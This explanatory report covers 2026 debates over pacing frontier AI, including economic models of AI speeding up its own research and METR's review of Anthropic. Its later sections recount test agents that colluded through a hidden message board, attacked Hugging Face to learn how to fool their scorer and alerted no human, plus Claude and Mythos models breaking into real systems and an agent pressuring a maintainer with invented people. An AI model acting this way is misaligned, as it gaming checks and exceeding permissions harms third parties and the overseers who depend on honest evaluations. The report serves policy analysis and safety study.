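# AI Insiders' Warnings About the Pace of Development and the Political Case for Speed

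## Who the insiders are and what the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies build general-purpose models that write text and software, solve scientific problems and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. During 2026, several leaders and employees of these companies publicly argued that the models are gaining ability faster than anyone is learning to keep them safe. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, wants developers to slow down so that safety work can catch up. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, has backed deliberate pacing and outside scrutiny. Some employees and some founders of the field go further and want a halt to development or a legal ban on the most powerful systems.

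President Donald Trump and several of his allies reply that American AI development must keep accelerating, mainly because of rivalry with China and the economic gains they expect. Other opponents, including some distinguished AI scientists, think the insiders exaggerate the danger. Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that AI will matter a great deal, but they disagree about how fast its capability should grow and who, if anyone, should be able to hold it back.

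An insider is an executive, researcher, former employee, or founder of the field who builds or has built advanced AI. Insiders do not all agree. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for helping to invent the methods behind today's models. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reports that he considers talk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He thinks control of AI by a few is the bigger danger.

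A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend; a misaligned system pursues something else. Insiders fear three kinds of catastrophe: loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it; misuse that causes mass casualties, for instance through a biological weapon; and cyber damage on a very large scale. In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory testing for nearly the same risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also included AI that automates AI research, which is less a harm in itself than a way the other harms could come about.

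Estimates of the odds vary, and they do not all refer to the same outcome. Amodei in 2025 put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to an Associated Press report that WPXI carried in December 2026. That phrase could include outcomes well short of extinction. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence with present methods, told TVW that the median AI researcher in a survey by the group AI Impacts put the chance that the technology "kills us all" at about 10%.

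### The stages of a model's life

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a deliberately simplified account of how a model is made. A company builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a huge amount of data, and then applies other techniques to draw out what the model can already do.

In pretraining the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers track progress with a number called the loss. They take text that the model has not seen, note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

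loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)

Perplexity, the other common measure, is the exponential of the loss, and lower values of both mean better prediction. Pachocki puts the loss on OpenAI's current test data at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. With this seemingly small drop in loss, models went from holding a conversation, as GPT-3.5 could, to having what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

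The second stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, so a company could hold its pretraining loss steady and still produce a more capable product.

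The next stage is testing, which in practice overlaps with training. Company staff and outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment. Testing has its own risks, and TVW mentions reports of models that broke out of their test environments and hacked into real companies. The company then uses the model internally for its own software and research, including research on the model's successor, before releasing it to the public. Wide adoption, in which firms, hospitals and government offices rebuild their work around the model, takes longer. The first two stages are development, while internal use, release and adoption are deployment.

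Insiders mostly want to slow the early stages of this sequence. Pachocki proposes common limits on perplexity, which would act on pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by the forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), calls the idea good but weaker than other ways of pacing. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes it up) and to improve its alignment work, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company also plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on better ones. A practical reason to act this early is that if nobody can predict what pretraining will yield, a check just before release comes after any dangerous ability already exists. Even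 an unreleased model can be stolen or help to build the next one.

The political case for speed tends to focus more on the AI industry and its products than on the training of new models. According to the Associated Press, Trump regards the industry as critical for global competition and as an engine of the American stock market. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 called on Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans in using AI. The electricity goal concerns data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Most of the other goals concern products people use, and none of the five determines how quickly a company should start its next pretraining run.

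The two sides are often arguing about different things. An insider who wants six more weeks before pretraining is asking for a delay in developing a new model, not for a hospital to give up the software it uses today. A politician who argues for faster adoption has not addressed that request. A government could in principle encourage adoption while restraining development.

That separation is incomplete, however. Large data centers train new models as well as serving old ones to customers, and slower training delays better products. The argument about competition with China also conflicts directly with the insiders' warnings, because staying ahead of a rival means leading in frontier capability, which comes from the early stages.

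### The warnings of 2023 to 2025

The dispute began over models that are now obsolete. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, while policymakers set up regulators, liability rules and a system for tracking large computing facilities. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that systems already on the market could stay there.

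Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, signed, as did the textbook author Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Decoder also found three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among the first signatories. But Roose (2023) noted two months later, in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that few people from the leading laboratories had signed. The number of signatures eventually passed 31,000.

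No pause followed. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) reported that the British government, in a paper released the same week as the letter, promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation". Max Tegmark, the physicist who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had never expected it to stop the companies, which he saw as locked in a "race to the bottom".

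In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, left Google so that he could speak more freely about the technology's dangers. He soon signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people in the field had signed by 30 May. This time the signers included company heads Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed.

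The organizers deliberately left specific measures out of the sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long list of interventions would dilute the message. The short statement attracted people who would not have signed a request for a pause, but it committed none of them to anything. Altman had told the Senate that same month that government should intervene. More than three years later, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Congress had still done little to rein in the industry.

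The next letter came from further down the hierarchy. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues asked for protection rather than for a slowdown. There were thirteen signers, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two with ties to Google DeepMind; six, all from OpenAI, withheld their names. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. Its argument was that companies know things about their systems that they have little duty to disclose, that confidentiality agreements silence the staff who could disclose them, and that ordinary whistleblower law is of little help because it covers illegal acts, while much of what worried the signers was legal. They wanted companies to

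- drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop using employees' vested pay as leverage;
- set up an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent body;
- tolerate open criticism, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
- refrain from retaliating against people who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI said it had reversed a disputed company policy, according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*. In autumn 2025, California enacted Senate Bill 53, which protects whistleblowers and requires AI companies to be open about their safety protocols.

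On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a second statement, which had broader support and made a harsher demand. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Hinton and Bengio among the signers, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the Democratic foreign-policy official Susan Rice. Its list of prominent signers includes no head of a leading AI company. The number of signers later passed 134,000. Eleven months after the statement's release, a bill to ban superintelligence reached Congress, with current employees of OpenAI and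 Google DeepMind among its public supporters.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023 but, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), thought a pause at that time "made little sense". He questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so there was little misbehavior to study. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argues that today's models show in detail what goes right and what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment before capability becomes critical could greatly reduce the danger.

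Two developments convinced him that a slowdown was necessary and not just useful. He writes that since about the summer of 2026, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has made progress drastically faster. Then in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own over many steps, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

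Amodei's account of 2023 answers only part of the pause letter. It is a good reply to the idea of halting for alignment experiments, but the letter also asked for regulators, audit rules and liability law. Work on those did not require more capable models, and six months in 2023 might have gone into it. Amodei now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing, and a pause in 2023 could have provided that time too.

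### The range of positions in December 2026

The most restrictive proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. According to Cappelletti, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion will be hard to apply. Computers have long beaten people at particular tasks, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when a system exceeded human ability across a broad enough range. The government's own vocabulary won't help, because since September 2026 it has used "super intelligence" for AI in general. The 2025 statement is milder than the bill in that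 its prohibition could end.

Others want a halt to all frontier development, whether or not it leads to superintelligence. A group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign for one in December, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, describes the halt as a pause that would give Congress time to write good law. The Sanders-Casar bill would similarly suspend the most advanced work until a new federal department sets safety rules. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) explains why slowing down does not satisfy this camp. He pictures a car going 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver has to stop. He had first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, but revised the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.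 The analogy is persuasive if the danger is close and would come without warning. Someone who expects to detect the danger in time, by testing each model before training the next, has a reason to prefer slowing down to stopping.

Amodei and, in a somewhat different form, OpenAI's leadership favor pacing, which employees of AI companies had pressed for in a July 2026 letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could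 rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Pacing can include pauses. In September, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether its rivals were working to comparable standards, and it says the suspension put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Under self-policing, companies adopt safety checks voluntarily and face no legal penalty for dropping them. Trump has encouraged self-policing, and the accord he signed in September with the heads of six technology companies relies largely on it.

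The last position is that development should not slow down. Aroneanu calls its supporters the "let it rip" camp and says that even they now see the position as untenable, but he is campaigning against them, and Trump has given no sign of agreeing. The accord does not commit Trump to a slower pace either, since auditors can inspect a company's safety work while its models improve as fast as before.

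## The argument that AI is speeding up its own development

Amodei's first reason for wanting a slower pace is that AI companies now use AI to do AI research. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI does a growing share of the work of building new AI models.
2. Research therefore goes faster, and each better model speeds up work on the next one.
3. Making models safe takes calendar time, because people can hurry experiments, audits and public decisions only so much.
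4. The gap between what models can do and what anyone knows how to make safe therefore grows.

Amodei writes that the process, left unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He is more worried about this because models already misbehave, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

The process in the first two steps is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term for different things. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover most technologies in history. Others reserve it for AI that builds its successor with no human involved, which is better called full recursive self-improvement. AI companies today have the partial kind, with humans still involved. Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent the full kind, and Anthropic intends its 14-day wait to slow the process.

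### A small model of the loop

AI can speed up research without making progress accelerate. Suppose that each doubling of capability takes k times as much research effort as the one before, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Suppose also that each doubling makes research m times as fast, because the researchers now have a better AI to work with. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × k/m

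With k = 2 and m = 1.5 the multiplier is 1.33. If one doubling took 12 months, the next takes 16 and the one after that about 21. AI helps more at every stage and progress still slows down, since the problems get harder faster than the help gets better. With k = 2 and m = 2.5 the multiplier is 0.8, and the doublings take 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7. Continued forever, those intervals add up to only 60 months, so capability would pass every limit within five years. No real process does that, and long before then k would rise or m would fall. (All of these numbers are illustrative.)

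The model also holds staff and computers fixed, while AI companies have been adding both very quickly. If those resources grow g times over each doubling, the multiplier becomes k/(m × g). If k and g are both 2, progress is steady with no help from AI, and an m of just 1.25 is enough to lower the multiplier to 0.8. A company in that position would speed up because of AI. But m is still well below k, so its progress would slow if it stopped buying computers and hiring people.

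Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out a fuller version. In their loop, better algorithms let the same computers produce a more capable model, and the more capable model helps researchers find better algorithms. The strength of the loop is a product of three terms:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms)

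The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Each of the others is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or computers. The economists call this self-sustaining acceleration. If the product is below 1, progress slows unless someone keeps adding staff or computers.

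They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many standard tests, or benchmarks. They find that acceleration would sustain itself if a gain of one point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived. If one point replaces one doubling in the small model, k is about 1.15 and m is about 1.09. Each point would then take 5 or 6% longer to gain than the last if resources stayed fixed.

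The economists call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it should not carry much weight. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and those reports may be far off. The economists also see ample evidence that the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published many figures on the first step. Its Claude models now write more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its software, Tom's Hardware reported. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April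 2026. No outsider has audited these figures. The last one also comes from a task whose results are easier to measure than those of much other research.

Engineers at Anthropic now each merge about eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, still thinks the increase implies a large gain. He finds that if each new line is as good and as concise as the old ones, coding agents more than double a researcher's total output in every standard economic model he tried. That is a big assumption, because AI can write long-winded code, and Kwa says some of his colleagues disagree with him.

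In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that comes closer to the claim in the first step. It estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result would be inflated if they overrate Claude's part in the work, though a constant bias would not easily explain so steep a rise.

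Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the research instantly and people did the rest as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any further gain would have to come from the help people get with the other 74%.

Some people extend the index's curve into the future. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that nearly all of it will be automated by the end of that year. That projection rests on only six months of data, which is very little. In a more careful paper from September 2026, Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others wrote that some extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028, but they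 called those extrapolations tentative.

### METR's review of Anthropic

The best evidence on the second step comes from people outside the company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff did the work, holding some fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

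METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or to 3. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

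Much depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that three of them, which finished training between July and October, appear in the report under codenames such as Model 2. Anthropic had itself reported a factor of 1.7 shortly before, in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model (the document on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes with it). In Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes the difference to having been able to include the newer, unreleased models.

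These models also bear on another reading of the data, in which Anthropic made one big jump and then returned to its old pace. The company's earlier numbers fit this reading quite well. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the old trend line, or roughly five months of progress at the old rate, while the later and less capable Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. According to thezvi, a single jump is still defensible based on the public models alone, but the internal models rule it out. I think a few data points can't quite rule it out, but they do make a lasting change of pace more likely.

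METR's result depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave a factor of 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement. It adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison.

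METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to make a model, does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, and that its fully autonomous work still contributes less. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already argued that a much smaller claim was hard to believe. It points out that a true fourfold gain would make AI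 as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details are commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is hard to dismiss for anyone who accepts the insiders' argument, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgment. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which is one point in favor of that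 judgment.

### What could hold the loop back

Even a real doubling of pace need not lead to a runaway. Growth in staff and computers may have roughly offset the rising difficulty of research in 2024 and 2025. If so, any help from AI would show up as acceleration, as in the example where k and g are both 2. METR's finding is therefore compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

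The economists describe several ways in which the loop could weaken. AI may help with some parts of research but not others, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and the supply of human researchers would then limit progress. Computing power could also be a limit, because ideas have to be tested. By one estimate they cite, 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. If automated researchers have to wait for the same computers, making them more capable will speed up progress less. Good data could also run short.

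The speedup could also be a temporary spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half, which looks like a breakthrough at first. But the second process now makes up nearly all of the remaining cost, so progress stalls until AI can improve that too. Some improvements also have a limit. Software that uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, can at most double its speed. The 52-fold gain on Anthropic's training-code test could be part of such a spurt.

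METR looked for such limits in algorithms, computing and data, and saw no evidence of any that would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But METR is not confident in that conclusion, and its understanding changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

Public data show less acceleration than METR's. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Since then, the best ECI score among public models has risen steadily by roughly 14 points a year in Epoch's data up to September 2026. If AI had been compounding its own progress across the industry all that time, the yearly gain should have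 grown. The technology writer Ramez Naam made a similar case that month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

This evidence counts against a strong feedback loop up to the summer of 2026. It is weaker evidence about the months since, because companies keep their most capable models in-house for some time before anyone else can test them. Flat scores on whole research tasks are also compatible with what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI mostly assists people who still run the projects.

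### Total speed-up and the part that AI causes

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. Six weeks later, METR reported that progress had about doubled. Both statements can be true because METR's headline figure is the total speed-up from all causes, while the system card is about the part caused by AI.

The second figure follows from the first and from METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. If progress is twice as fast as before, the increase equals 100% of the old rate, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Using the measured 1.9 instead of 2 gives about 1.7. Both results are less than a doubling and are consistent with the "at least 1.5" that thezvi quotes from the same system card.

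The agreement is fragile, however. At the top of METR's range, where total progress is three times as fast, the same calculation gives 2.6 for AI alone, and at the bottom it gives about 1.24. The baselines also differ, because METR compares the present with 2024 and 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report used a baseline of no AI at all and found that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). If AI had already made research 10 or 15% faster in the earlier period, a further 1.8-fold speedup would make research about twice as fast as it would be without AI.

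Anthropic was less certain in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate in the unpublished version of the August report was just below two, and that it considered a higher factor plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

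The difference between 1.97 and 2 is scientifically unimportant, but it matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which treats a dramatic acceleration of research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that on her reading Anthropic has now crossed the line for dramatic acceleration. McCandlish accepts many of METR's conclusions and has promised the company's own analysis of where it stands.

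### Whether safety research can keep up

The third step has the least evidence behind it. If AI speeds up research in general, it may speed up safety research too. OpenAI hopes to build an automated researcher by March 2028 and wants it to advance alignment as well as capability. Amodei expects well-made AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If safety work sped up as much as capability work, the fourth step would not follow.

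The argument can survive a weaker premise, though. The gap grows whenever safety work speeds up by less than capability work does. Take a safety program that used to need 24 months, half of it for research and half for outside audits and public decisions. If AI makes the research three times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the program takes 4 + 12 = 16 months. If capability meanwhile advances at twice its old rate, those 16 months bring 32 months' worth of the old progress. Safety work has become much faster and has still lost ground. (These numbers, too, are only illustrative.)

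There is some reason to expect such a lag. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, and safety research includes both easy and hard checks. A researcher can plant a known flaw in a model and see at once whether an automated tool finds it. Finding out whether a capable model is hiding its aims is much harder, because a model that hides them well gives the same answers as one with nothing to hide. If researchers use an AI assistant whose own alignment is in doubt, they also have to check its work, which takes up part of the time it saved.

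A company can, however, choose where its AI labor goes. If running more copies of Claude on alignment helps, Anthropic could move them there from capability research, which would slow that research and speed up alignment without a pause. Slowing down could also delay safety research, since a better model might be a better alignment researcher. How much this matters depends on what today's models can contribute. If they can already do useful alignment work, a six-month delay gives them six more months to do it before a more dangerous model exists. If they can't, most of the benefit of waiting has to come from what people do with the time.

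## The argument from AI agents that attacked real systems

Amodei's other reason for slowing down is that AI agents OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents did little damage, but Amodei's argument is about what a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

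*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of what followed. Two of the three researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

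By one estimate, 30 to 40% of the ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the hacking. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got the flag, so they spent the next days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have passed on the first night.

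The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records that might show how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early the next morning, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

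Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI named its own models as the source five days later.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% had this as their primary motive and about 30% were mainly after solutions or other agents' records, although the two motives were often hard to separate. Early accounts, such as Fortune's (2026) in late July, said the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the test answers, and OpenAI still lists the search for solutions as a primary driver. The difference matters because stealing an answer gets an agent around one task, while an agent that studies the scorer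 is learning to fool whatever checks its work, and people rely on such checks to decide whether a model is safe.

The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face lay outside the task. One agent reasoned that it should continue the attack anyway because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase took part. A few declined on ethical grounds. None alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found at most six that considered doing so.

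The investigators had far more text than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any redaction important to their conclusions. Their agreement with the company did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which matters a great deal to Amodei's argument.

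### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into an outside organization's real systems. Three organizations were affected, and the two that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

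According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and continued after recognizing that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

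The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found another case in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The agents did not escape, since AISI had deliberately given them internet access, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organization disclosed more cases on the same day.

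After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. AISI's findings, published five days later, came from a different tester and described a different kind of misbehavior, but they involved models from the same two developers.

### From the incidents to catastrophe

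Amodei grants that the attack on Hugging Face hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. His inference runs roughly as follows:

1. Today's agents are misaligned enough to attack outside systems when that seems useful to them.
2. In 6 to 12 months some agents will be much more capable and no better aligned.
3. Neither the developers' safeguards nor other people's defenses will be sure to stop them.
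4. A swarm of such agents could therefore take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He implies the third step when he refers to AI that grows more powerful "without the necessary guardrails". He wrote in September 2026, so he means the period from about March to September 2027.

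Amodei describes what a swarm could do, which is a weaker claim than predicting that one will do it, but the possibility alone can justify a lot of caution. A hypothetical 2% chance of $300 billion in damage, for example, is an expected loss of $6 billion. But made-up probabilities can justify almost any precaution this way, so the case for caution depends on how well the evidence supports the steps in the argument.

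### Whether later models would behave the same way

OpenAI's investigation gives reason to expect the behavior to persist. The company found that, during a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe its systems beyond the permitted limits became more frequent, and training then reinforced them. Unauthorized messages between agents also increased. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to cheat whenever the grader fails to detect it, and a more capable model can find more ways to cheat, including more elaborate ones.

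Developers can also change what they reward. OpenAI now trains models to recognize when a task is broken and stop or ask for help, and to distrust instructions from other agents that lack authority. Anthropic notes that only the newest of its three models stopped on its own, but warns against concluding much from three cases that were not matched.

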